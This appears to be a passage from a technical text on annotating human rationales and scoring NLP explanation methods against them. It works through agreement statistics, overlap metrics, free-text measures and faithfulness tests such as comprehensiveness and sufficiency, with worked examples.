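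The 2018 dataset e-SNLI, by Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues, added explanations to more than half a million sentence pairs labeled for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Annotators saw the label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. Software checked that each explanation had at least three words and did not copy either sentence.

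*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts highlights from these two datasets and five others into a common format. The table gives the average text length in tokens and the share of the text that annotators marked in the training data.

| Dataset | Task | What annotators marked | Tokens | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Words and phrases | 774 | 9.4% |
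| FEVER | Does the text support or refute a claim? | Sentences | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about the text true? | Sentences | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a common-sense question? | Words in the question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | How are two sentences related? | Words | 16 | 27.3% |
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment change an outcome in a clinical trial? | Passages | 4,761 | 1.3% |
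| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question yes or no? | The passage with the answer | 3,583 | 6.6% |

All seven sets count as human rationales, but their annotators answered different questions. Tan could not determine the exact wording of the question from 8 of the 18 papers that collected free-text explanations.

### Enough words, or every word

The most important choice in the instructions is whether to ask annotators for enough words to justify the label or for every word that supports it. Take the film review from earlier: "The plot is thin and the first hour drags, but the two leads are wonderful and I left the cinema smiling". If the instructions ask for enough words, one annotator can mark only "wonderful" and another only "smiling", and both are correct even though their highlights don't overlap. If they ask for every supporting word, both annotators should mark "wonderful" and "smiling",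 and one may add "but" because it gives more weight to the praise that follows.

Under the exhaustive instruction, an annotator who leaves "smiling" unmarked thinks it does not support the label. Under the other instruction, the annotator may have left it out only because they had already marked enough. If a model then highlights "smiling", an evaluator can fairly count that as a mistake only if the annotations are exhaustive. An instruction to mark "every relevant word" would still be ambiguous, since "thin" and "drags" are relevant but count against the label. Tan notes that researchers often ask only for words that support the label, although the label of a mixed review depends on which side outweighs the other.

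DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for some of their texts, which show roughly how much the original annotators left out. In the validation data for film reviews, the original highlights cover 7.45% of the text and the exhaustive ones cover 19.10%. Based on their totals, the exhaustive version has about 12 marked passages per review instead of 8, and each passage is nearly twice as long. Different people did the exhaustive marking, so the instruction to be exhaustive may not explain the whole difference.

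Some datasets combine the two approaches. In e-SNLI, an explanation of "entailment" had to cover every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not repeat, while one reason was enough for the other two labels. David Wadden and colleagues combined the approaches more neatly in 2020, when they collected evidence for scientific claims. They told annotators to remove any sentence that was unnecessary given the rest of the evidence, but let them record several such minimal sets for the same claim. For the film review, "wonderful" and "smiling" would be two separate sets, and a model could match either.

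Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the wording of the instructions matters. They compared seven instructions on 100 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts, and 100 questions from CoS-E, with three workers marking each text. Four of the instructions were vague and asked for "words" or "parts" that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth, more precise instruction told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the label. The other two added examples of either short or long highlights to a vague instruction.

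On SST-2, workers who followed the removal instruction marked 21% of the words, compared with 29% to 38% under the vague instructions, and they agreed with each other most. Whether the instructions asked for "words" or "parts" made no consistent difference. Examples of long highlights led workers to mark more (45%), but neither kind of example made them agree more. The removal instruction also produced the shortest highlights on CoS-E, though most of the findings about agreement did not hold there. Annotators who follow this instruction can miss redundant evidence. The film review is still clearly positive without "wonderful" because of "smiling", and vice versa, so a strict annotator might mark neither.

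The instruction also changed which explanation method scored highest. Chiang and Lee produced highlights for an SST-2 classifier with five methods and measured how well each agreed with the workers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The Gradient method scores a word by how much a small change in its numerical representation would affect the output. Integrated Gradients adds up such effects between a blank input and the real one. When workers had marked words that "support" the label, Gradient scored 0.42 and Integrated Gradients 0.39. With the removal instruction, Integrated Gradients led by 0.47 to 0.42. The score for Integrated Gradients varied by 0.13 across the seven instructions, more than the gap between these two methods under any single instruction.

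These differences are small for an experiment with 100 sentences, and each score reflects only the closest of the three workers. The instruction also determined how many words each method could highlight, because Chiang and Lee matched this number to the human average. Some of the changes in rank could therefore be noise, but a lead of a few hundredths on one set of annotations is still weak evidence that a method is better, since another reasonable instruction might reverse it.

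### Finding people who do the task

Chiang and Lee hand-picked the workers for the instruction experiments because an earlier experiment on recruitment had gone badly. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which lets researchers set a minimum approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. With a minimum of 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no marked words, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. With a minimum of 95%, about 1.7% of workers submitted empty annotations.

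Some workers at every threshold did poor work, marking only the first word or scattering their marks over words such as "the", and so did some holders of Amazon's "Master" qualification. Working time was hard to interpret. Chiang and Lee expected an item to take about 40 seconds, but on SST-2 the workers recruited at the lowest threshold averaged 71 seconds and the others about 30. They eventually gave workers ten similar tasks and selected those who consistently did them properly. A paid trial like this is probably the best protection available, but researchers may end up choosing people who annotate as they themselves would, which Chiang and Lee say they tried to avoid.

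Long or technical texts cost much more to annotate. DeYoung and colleagues paid $8.50 an hour for exhaustive highlights on film reviews, which took about five minutes each. For clinical trial reports they hired medical professionals, who needed 31 minutes per report at an average cost of $13. On BoolQ they offered crowd workers $1.50 for a task that turned out to take 21 minutes, or just over $4 an hour. They say the low rate was unintended, and a short pilot would have revealed it.

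### Whose label the annotator explains

Annotators for e-SNLI explained labels they had not chosen. People can usually find something to write in support of a given label, even one they would not have chosen. In newer datasets such as LiveNLI, annotators choose a label and explain it in the same step. Researchers call these explanations ecologically valid because each one explains a judgement its writer actually made.

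Tan questions whether people can explain every task they can do. Following the philosopher Robert Wilson and the psychologist Frank Keil, he argues that explaining something takes more understanding than predicting it. Most people know that you shouldn't slap a stranger, but few could explain why with a moral theory. Tan admits that language researchers may not want moral theory from their annotators. His stronger point is that people also write explanations for incorrect labels and for tasks they do badly, so the fact that an annotator wrote an explanation is no evidence that they knew why the label was right.

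Researchers can at least ask annotators to label each text before showing them the correct answer, and drop tasks that people often get wrong. This doesn't identify tasks that people do well but can't explain, so other people can check the explanations for those. Hongming Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected 1,365 reasons for how to resolve ambiguous pronouns and had five more annotators judge each one. They kept the 992 that at least four judged reasonable. This check removes explanations that make no sense to other people, but it would miss a mistake that the annotators share.

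### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is a poor measure for highlights, because most words in a text are unmarked and annotators agree on those almost automatically. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect if the same marks had been distributed at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

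An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Suppose that under the exhaustive instruction one annotator marks "wonderful" and "smiling" in the 21-word film review, while the other marks those two and "but". They disagree on one word in 21, or 0.048. Of their 42 judgements, 5 are "marked" and 37 are "unmarked", so two judgements drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 5 × 37 / (42 × 41) = 0.215. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.048/0.215, or about 0.78.

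Now suppose the instruction asks only for enough words, so one annotator marks "wonderful" and the other "smiling". Raw agreement falls only from 95% to 90%, but alpha drops to −0.025, even though both annotators followed the instruction. (In practice, researchers calculate alpha over a whole dataset.) A low alpha can therefore mean careless work, an unclear instruction, or a text that offers several good answers, and researchers can't tell which from alpha alone.

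*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which trains a small network to predict human highlights, reports alphas for three datasets: 0.84 for SST-2 (sentiment), 0.64 for CoLA (where annotators marked what makes a sentence ungrammatical), and 0.46 for HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts). A common rule of thumb treats data above 0.8 as reliable and below about 0.67 as doubtful. One might expect higher agreement on SST-2 than on CoLA, since a short review often has one or two obviously emotional words, while a grammatical error can lie in the relation between two words, either of which an annotator could mark.

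However, the three values are not directly comparable. Two people annotated each of the SST-2 and CoLA test sets for Mihaila's project, while HateXplain came with highlights from three annotators. Mihaila also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce the training highlights for SST-2 and CoLA, after refining its instructions on 30 human-annotated examples per dataset. He describes the annotation of the test sets as independent. Independence matters because if two annotators correct a model's draft instead of starting from an unmarked text, they will tend to keep the same words, and alpha will partly measure their willingness to accept the draft. A test set built that way would also favour explanation methods that resemble the model that wrote the drafts.

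DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.85 for annotator agreement in ERASER, but for several datasets they compared each annotator with the majority vote. That vote includes the annotator's own marks, so the kappas for those datasets are higher than they would be if two annotators were compared with each other.

### One version or all of them

Once several people have annotated a text, researchers can merge their answers or keep them separate. They usually merge highlights by keeping the words that most annotators marked. This works reasonably well for exhaustive highlights but can fail for non-exhaustive ones. If three annotators mark "wonderful", "smiling" and "left the cinema smiling", the majority highlight is "smiling", which omits the praise for the actors. If the third had marked "leads" instead, no word would have a majority and the merged highlight would be empty. Free-text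 explanations can't be merged by voting, so researchers who want a single reference have to choose one.

People can justify the same label with different kinds of reasoning, so a single explanation per item can miss some of them. *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen et al., 2025) sorted the explanations for 1,002 items from e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, into eight types of reasoning. Six types rely on the text, for example on word meaning or on something the premise doesn't mention, and two rely on knowledge of the world. Each item had three explanations for the same label, and on 613 items (61.2%) these fell into more than one type. The share was highest for entailment, at 78%. One annotator did the main classification, and a second agreed closely on a separate sample of 201 explanations (kappa 0.86). The 61.2% slightly overstates the differences between people, because the study split some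 long explanations into parts and classified each part separately.

Highlights hide many of these differences. In one case, two annotators explained a label by marking the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", so an evaluator who had only the highlights would record perfect agreement. But one annotator reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

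In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the same group applied this classification to 1,404 explanations from LiveNLI and 1,933 from VariErr, two datasets in which annotators explained their own labels. They compared four annotators in each. When all four had chosen the same label, two of their explanations belonged to the same type 62% of the time in LiveNLI and 76% in VariErr. The annotators also favored different types of explanation. One person in LiveNLI relied on social norms and other background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. The explanations in a dataset with only one per item may therefore reflect the habits of whoever wrote each one. Researchers can't check this in e-SNLI because it doesn't identify its annotators.

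*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) found that people can keep the same label but change their reason for it. The researchers had five people judge each of 225 hypotheses, first against a written premise and later against the photograph it described, which gave 2,250 labels with explanations. They then compared each person's two explanations for the 170 hypotheses on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 of these 850 pairs, the person kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 they kept the label but gave a different reason. The reason therefore changed in about 40% of the pairs where the label clearly stayed the same. Some change is unsurprising because a photograph contains new evidence, and the researchers had chosen items that were likely to be affected. But comparing only the labels would have missed the change in those 157 pairs.

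If a dataset keeps only one explanation per example, an evaluator can't tell whether a model's explanation is wrong or matches one that another annotator gave. The evaluator also can't measure how closely people's explanations match each other, which would show how high a score a model could reasonably reach. It is easy to keep every explanation once people have written them, but paying for several per example is expensive.

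Language models might supply the missing versions more cheaply. *LiTEx* had three models write several explanations for each item and checked whether these covered the range of the human ones on a two-dimensional map of meaning. The models covered all the human explanations on 2% to 4% of items when given only the sentences and the label. With a description of the eight types of reasoning, they did so on 11% to 18%, and covered at least one human explanation on more than half. Such maps distort distances, so the exact percentages mean little, and newer models may do better. For now, generated explanations are more useful for finding reasons that annotators missed, which a person can then check, than for replacing a second and third annotator.

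## Scoring a model's explanation against a human one

Once annotators have explained a set of examples, an evaluator needs a formula to measure how closely a model's explanations match theirs. The choice among common formulas can change how far apart two models score, and sometimes which one ranks higher.

### Overlap between highlights

For example, in the ten-word review "The acting is simply wonderful throughout and I laughed aloud", Annotator 1 marks words 4 to 6 ("simply wonderful throughout") and word 9 ("laughed"). Model A highlights the same words plus word 7 ("and"). Model B highlights word 5 ("wonderful") and words 8 to 10 ("I laughed aloud").

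Token-level measures treat each highlight as a set of words. Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model found. F1 combines them so that the result is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model A's five words include all four of the annotator's (precision 0.80, recall 1.00), so its token F1 is 0.89. Model B's four words include only two of the annotator's, "wonderful" and "laughed" (precision and recall both 0.50), so its token F1 is 0.50.

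Span-level measures compare whole phrases. The intersection over union (IoU) of two spans is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in at least one of them. In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues count a model's span as a match if its IoU with any annotated span is above 0.5, and then calculate F1 from the matches. Model A's first span has an IoU of 3/4 with the annotator's, and its second is identical, so its span F1 is 1.00. Each of model B's spans has an IoU of 1/3 with the nearest annotated span, so its span F1 is 0.

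Now suppose that annotator 2, who is just as careful, marks "wonderful" and "I laughed aloud".

| | Token F1, annotator 1 | Span F1, annotator 1 | Token F1, annotator 2 | Span F1, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Switching from token F1 to span F1 widens model A's lead from 0.39 to 1.00. Switching to annotator 2 reverses the ranking.

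The choice of measure alone can also reverse a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of a method in which one network selects words and another classifies the text from those words. On film reviews, the version trained only on labels had a token F1 of 0.322 and a span F1 of 0.012. The version also trained on human highlights had a lower token F1 (0.285) but a higher span F1 (0.124).

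Token F1 is the better choice when exact boundaries don't matter, though long phrases influence it more than short ones. Span F1 suits explanations that people read as phrases or sentences, since every span has equal weight. Its drawback is the sharp threshold. If an annotator marks "wonderful" and a model highlights "wonderful throughout", the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the highlight gets no credit.

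Researchers also use the name "IoU-F1" for different calculations. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) drops the threshold and averages each span's best IoU, which would give model B 0.33 against annotator 1 instead of 0. The formula in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, compares the two full sets of words and is algebraically identical to token F1, so model B would get 0.50. An IoU-F1 score reported without its definition can't be compared with scores from other papers.

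### Continuous scores

Many explanation methods give every word a score and leave the evaluator to decide how many words to highlight. One solution is to highlight as many words as the annotator marked, but this gives the method information that it wouldn't have on a new text. Another is to evaluate the whole ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The evaluator moves down the ranking one word at a time and calculates precision (P) and recall (R) at each step. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, gives the formula:

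AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Suppose a method ranks "wonderful" first, followed by "acting", "laughed", "simply" and "throughout". Annotator 1 marked all of these words except "acting", so recall rises by 0.25 at each of the other four. Precision at those four words is 1.00, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80, which gives an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.80. The area would have been 1.00 if the method had ranked "acting" below the four marked words.

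AUPRC fits when nobody has chosen a cut-off yet. If users will see a highlight with a fixed cut-off, the evaluator should score that highlight, because a good ranking of words can still produce a bad highlight. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses token F1 for methods that select words and mean average precision, which is AUPRC averaged over texts, for methods that give each word a score. The two measures are on different scales, so a 0.6 on one is not equivalent to a 0.6 on the other.

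### Several human explanations

With two annotators, an evaluator can keep the best match, take the average, or combine the annotations into soft labels.

Model A scores 0.89 and model B scores 1.00 under best-match scoring. This method is reasonable if each annotator gave a complete and acceptable explanation, since a model should not lose points for agreeing with one person instead of another. However, extra references can raise a best-match score but never lower it, even for a random highlight, so every method must be scored against the same number of references.

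The average gives model A 0.67 and model B 0.75. Averaging favours compromises, so a highlight of all six words that either annotator marked would score 0.80, more than either annotator's own highlight (0.75).

Soft labels give each word a weight equal to the share of annotators who marked it. Here "wonderful" and "laughed" get 1, while "simply", "throughout", "I" and "aloud" get 0.5. If a word weighted 0.5 counts as half a match, model A scores 0.67 and model B 0.75. These scores equal the averages because both annotators marked four words. Soft labels are more useful with continuous scores, since ranking "wonderful" above "simply" can then raise a method's score. *Disagreeing Rationales* uses AUPRC in this way to compare a model's attention, the weights it gives to words during its computation, with annotators' level of agreement on each word.

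### Baselines

These scores mean little without a baseline. In the ten-word review, four words chosen at random would average a token F1 of 0.40 against either annotator. Five random words would average 0.44, the same as model A's score against annotator 2. Highlighting all ten words scores 0.57, which is higher than model B's 0.50 against annotator 1. Random rankings of the ten words average an AUPRC of 0.53. In longer texts, the average AUPRC of random rankings approaches the share of words the annotator marked.

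For a second baseline, the evaluator lists the words that annotators marked most often in the training data and highlights them wherever they occur. For film reviews, the list would include words such as "wonderful" and "boring", and it could score quite well without any access to the model. If an explanation method scores no better than this list, its score is not evidence that it found anything beyond the task's usual vocabulary.

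Agreement between people provides a reference level for a model's score. The two annotators score 0.50 against each other, so it would be odd to criticise a model for scoring 0.55 against one of them. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should score one annotator against the others, then score the model against those same people. A model can score above the level of human agreement, because highlighting all six words scores 0.80 against each annotator.

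### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues published the first ERASER results in 2019. The table shows the F1 of human annotators, the scores of BERT-to-BERT, and the best AUPRC among three scoring methods. BERT-to-BERT used two copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. One copy learned from human highlights to select text, and the other classified the example from that text alone. The scoring methods were attention, gradients, and LIME, which repeatedly perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

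| Dataset | Human F1 | BERT-to-BERT token F1 | BERT-to-BERT span F1 | Best AUPRC | Random AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | not measured | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.525 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.799 | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.417 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.871 | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.749 | 0.412 | 0.416 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
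| CoS-E | 0.654 | 0.519 | 0.389 | 0.606 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.799 | 0.701 | 0.704 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

The random column changes the reading of the AUPRC results. CoS-E has the highest AUPRC in the table, but random scores do almost as well there, and both gradients and LIME did worse than random. The 0.513 on e-SNLI is a much better result. (The random figure for CoS-E is oddly high for a dataset in which annotators marked about a quarter of the words.)

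DeYoung and colleagues gave no random baseline for the systems that select text, although one was needed for the film reviews. In the validation reviews, exhaustive highlights covered about 19% of the text. If the test reviews are similar, highlighting every word would give a token F1 of about 0.32. This is about the same as the best score any system achieved on this dataset, 0.322, which came from the version trained only on labels.

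The human F1 values, like the kappas for the same datasets, are somewhat inflated because the majority vote can include the annotator's own marks. BERT-to-BERT still came fairly close to them on FEVER and e-SNLI, but it was far below them on BoolQ and the film reviews. On the film reviews, it could select only whole sentences, while people had marked shorter phrases.

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compared experts' highlights in medical notes with highlights taken from a model that assigns diagnosis codes to the notes, and found very little agreement. Passages chosen by Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model, agreed best with the experts' highlights. But Gemini had not assigned the codes, so its passages could match the experts' without explaining the coding model's decisions.

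### Words, pairs and spans

Some tasks depend on relations between two texts, which highlighting separate words can't show. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations made of single tokens, token pairs with one token from each text, and span pairs. The comparison covered two fairly small models, BERT and BART, on SNLI (the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI) and FEVER. Sun reprinted it in a 2026 doctoral thesis.

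The scores depend heavily on whether the evaluator compares pairs or the words inside them. Suppose an annotator explains why "A man sleeps" contradicts "A person eats" by linking "man" with "person" and "sleeps" with "eats". A method that links "man" with "eats" and "sleeps" with "person" has found all four words but neither pair. It would have a perfect score for words and zero for pairs. The results for BERT on SNLI, with attention as the scoring method, show the same problem (mean average precision in percent):

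| Explanation | What is compared | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span pairs | Pairs | 57.4 | 33.8 |
| Token pairs | Pairs | 37.0 | 23.4 |
| Span pairs | Words | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| Token pairs | Words | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| Single tokens | Words | 77.6 | 76.3 |

For the span pairs, the score of 57.4 is stronger evidence of agreement with people than the score of 78.3, because it is 23.6 points above random while the higher score is only 1.3 points above. Comparing raw scores across levels is misleading because both the difficulty of a match and the random baseline change with the unit.

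Sun and colleagues conclude that span pairs agree best with human annotations when the evaluator compares pairs. Their results support this fairly well, since span pairs beat the random baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, model and scoring method. Single tokens fell below their baseline in 10 of 12.

### Comparing free text

For free-text explanations, the oldest measures count shared words. BLEU, developed for machine translation, is based on the share of the model's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in the human reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR matches individual words and, if there are several references, keeps the best score.

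A person might write the explanation "The reviewer complains about the story but loved the acting and enjoyed the film". A model could give the same reason by writing "Strong performances outweigh the thin plot", which shares only the word "the" with the human explanation. Another model could write "The reviewer loved the story but complains about the acting and enjoyed the film". This uses the same words as the human explanation and matches 11 of its 13 two-word sequences, but it reverses the reviewer's opinions of the story and the acting.

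Embedding measures handle the first problem better. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning in its context. BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "performances" can match "acting". BLEURT is a language model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. Both measures can still miss the reversed reason, because the reversed sentence is about the same things.

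Two explanations can also differ because they give different but sound reasons. In *LITEX*, human explanations for the same label became less similar as they covered more types of reasoning. *LITEX* also compared each GPT-4o explanation with several human references and kept the best match. The average BLEU was still only 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving GPT-4o a description of the reasoning types raised the average to 0.074. A low BLEU is therefore normal even for a capable model, and is weak evidence that its explanations are bad.

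A person or a language model can instead read both explanations and grade whether they give the same reason, part of it, or a different one. This could catch both the paraphrase and the reversal, though a language model's grades need checking against people's. By contrast, *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) had ChatGPT and trained annotators rate explanations on their own, scoring informativeness and clarity from 1 to 7.

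### How well text measures follow human judgement

*e-ViL* (2021) tested ten measures on 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. Usually three people judged whether each explanation justified the answer. A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure's scores and the human scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings of the explanations are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

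| Measure | All datasets | VQA-X (questions about photos) | e-SNLI-VE (image and hypothesis) | VCR (film scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

Even the best overall correlation is too weak to predict which of two explanations people would prefer. The measures did worst on VCR, perhaps because its explanations are more speculative and the same answer can be justified in more ways.

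Other studies found somewhat stronger correlations. For explanations of implicit hate speech, *Chain of Explanation* (2022) reports that BLEURT correlated best with human ratings, at 0.50 for informativeness and 0.41 for clarity. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) also found that BERTScore and BLEURT correlated with ratings better than word overlap did, in this case for human-written descriptions of probability diagrams. The raters agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity), even after the researchers removed the explanations that divided them most, which limits how accurately any measure can predict their ratings.

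How well an automatic metric correlates with human ratings also depends on what people rate. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore matched ratings of grammar well, but often differed from ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. People approved a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores.

Some reference explanations are poor, and a model that writes a better one will lose points for it. *WT5?!* (2020) used BLEU to score explanations on CoS-E, but warned that many of the human explanations in that dataset were low-quality or made no sense. In *e-ViL*, people answered "no" or "weak no" for about 17% of the reference explanations in e-SNLI-VE.

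Evaluators also need a rule for wrong answers, because the human explanation justifies the correct one. *e-ViL* gives an explanation zero if the model's answer is wrong, so the combined score equals the average explanation score for correct answers multiplied by the model's accuracy. Its best model answered 80.5% of the VQA-X questions correctly and averaged 71.5 out of 100 for those explanations, giving a combined score of 57.6. This rule prevents a model from scoring high when it answers only a few easy questions correctly and explains those answers well. But the combined score can also rise when only the answers improve, so evaluators should also report accuracy and the explanation score separately.

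## Whether human explanations are a valid standard

Every formula in the previous section treats the annotator's explanation as correct. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* makes this assumption explicit, calling strong overlap with human highlights "a good indicator that sensible rationales have been selected". But a highlight can seem sensible to a reader and still misidentify the parts of the input that the model relied on.

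Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that films by the director Maren Dahl get good reviews, and relies on her name. It receives "Maren Dahl's new film is moving and well acted" and outputs "positive". An annotator marks "moving and well acted" as the reason for that label. One explanation method highlights "Maren Dahl's", the words the classifier used, and gets a token F1 of 0. Another method highlights "moving and well acted", which the classifier ignored, and gets a token F1 of 1. A developer who chose the method with the higher score would not see that the classifier relies on the director's name.

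More careful annotation would not help, because a better annotator would mark "moving and well acted" even more reliably. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. Their example is systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, produces a justification for each output. The justifications will resemble what people write, but nothing in that training connects them to how the classifier reached its output.

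### Two measures that leave the annotator out

Deleting words, which some methods do to produce a highlight, can also test whether a highlight is faithful. DeYoung and colleagues included two measures that work this way in ERASER, based on earlier work:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlight alone)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chose for the full text. If the highlight contains the words the classifier relied on, p should fall sharply when the highlight is removed and hardly at all when only the highlight remains. A faithful highlight therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score.

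For the review of Dahl's film, the probabilities might look like this:

| Text that the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.95 |
| Review without "Maren Dahl's" | 0.55 |
| "Maren Dahl's" alone | 0.93 |
| Review without "moving and well acted" | 0.94 |
| "moving and well acted" alone | 0.58 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |

The highlight on the name has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. The annotator's highlight has a comprehensiveness of 0.01 and a sufficiency of 0.37. The highlight on the name is better on both measures, which reverses the ranking by token F1.

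The same conflict appears in ERASER's results. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues measured comprehensiveness by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the effects on the output. On film reviews, attention agreed with annotators better than LIME did (an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME was more comprehensive (0.187 against 0.129). The contrast was bigger on clinical trial reports, where attention agreed with annotators far better than random scores did, yet removing its top-ranked words affected the output no more than removing random ones. That classifier was poor at its task, so it may not have relied on any particular words. On FEVER and e-SNLI there was no conflict, because LIME came first on both agreement and comprehensiveness.

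Sun reports a similar trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with annotators for explanations that link spans of text, although these explanations did best on most properties. In hate speech detection, *Disagreeing Rationales* found a weak negative correlation (−0.28) between AUPRC and its version of comprehensiveness. An evaluator who reports only one of these properties can't assume that the other would give the same ranking.

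### How human highlights do on these measures

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied the two measures to the human highlights themselves. If human highlights are a good standard for a model's explanations, the words people marked should be both necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction.

Carton and colleagues used six datasets. Three involve classifying a single text: film reviews, short review excerpts (SST), and Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks. The other three (MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI) require relating one text to another. A rule derived the SST highlights from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so those highlights are only indirectly human. On each dataset, Carton and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads text in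 order) and RoBERTa (a successor to BERT).

They counted negative sufficiency differences as zero and subtracted the result from 1, so that higher values are better. The highlight on Dahl's name has a sufficiency of 0.98 by this definition, and the annotator's highlight has 0.63. The rest of the discussion of their study uses this definition.

Human highlights did not score consistently well, and the same highlight can score well or badly depending on the model. With RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, and their sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC. In five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or the random forest.

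Four of their examples show why a low or high value is hard to interpret:

| Example | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, with a highlight that omits the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | The annotator left out necessary words |
| A comment with two attacks, only one of them marked | 1.0 | 0.001 | The unmarked attack was enough for the output |
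| "Sits" and "laying", marked as a contradiction | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model had not learned the contradiction from these words alone |
| A harmless comment with nothing marked | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model outputs "no attack" even for a blank comment |

Annotators caused the problem in the first two rows, while in the others the fault lay with the model or the measure.

Results also differed by label. In FEVER, removing the highlighted evidence changed the output more when the text refuted the claim than when it supported it. To find out whether such differences came from the model's default output, Carton and colleagues calculated a "null difference", which is how far the probability falls when the model receives no text at all. They then rescaled both measures:

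normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty highlight) / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

The classifier in the Dahl example gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 for a blank text, so the null difference is 0.45 and an empty highlight has a sufficiency of 0.55. Normalisation lowers sufficiency from 0.98 to 0.96 for the name and from 0.63 to 0.18 for the annotator's highlight. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.89 for the name and 0.02 for the annotator's highlight.

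After this correction, the highlights for harmless Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than empty ones, and the gap between labels in FEVER largely disappeared. On film reviews and MultiRC, highlights were still more comprehensive for negative or false labels, so the models' default outputs do not explain those gaps. The correction also removed most of the apparent advantage of the weaker models. Even with the correction, the values sometimes kept changing during RoBERTa's training after its accuracy had settled.

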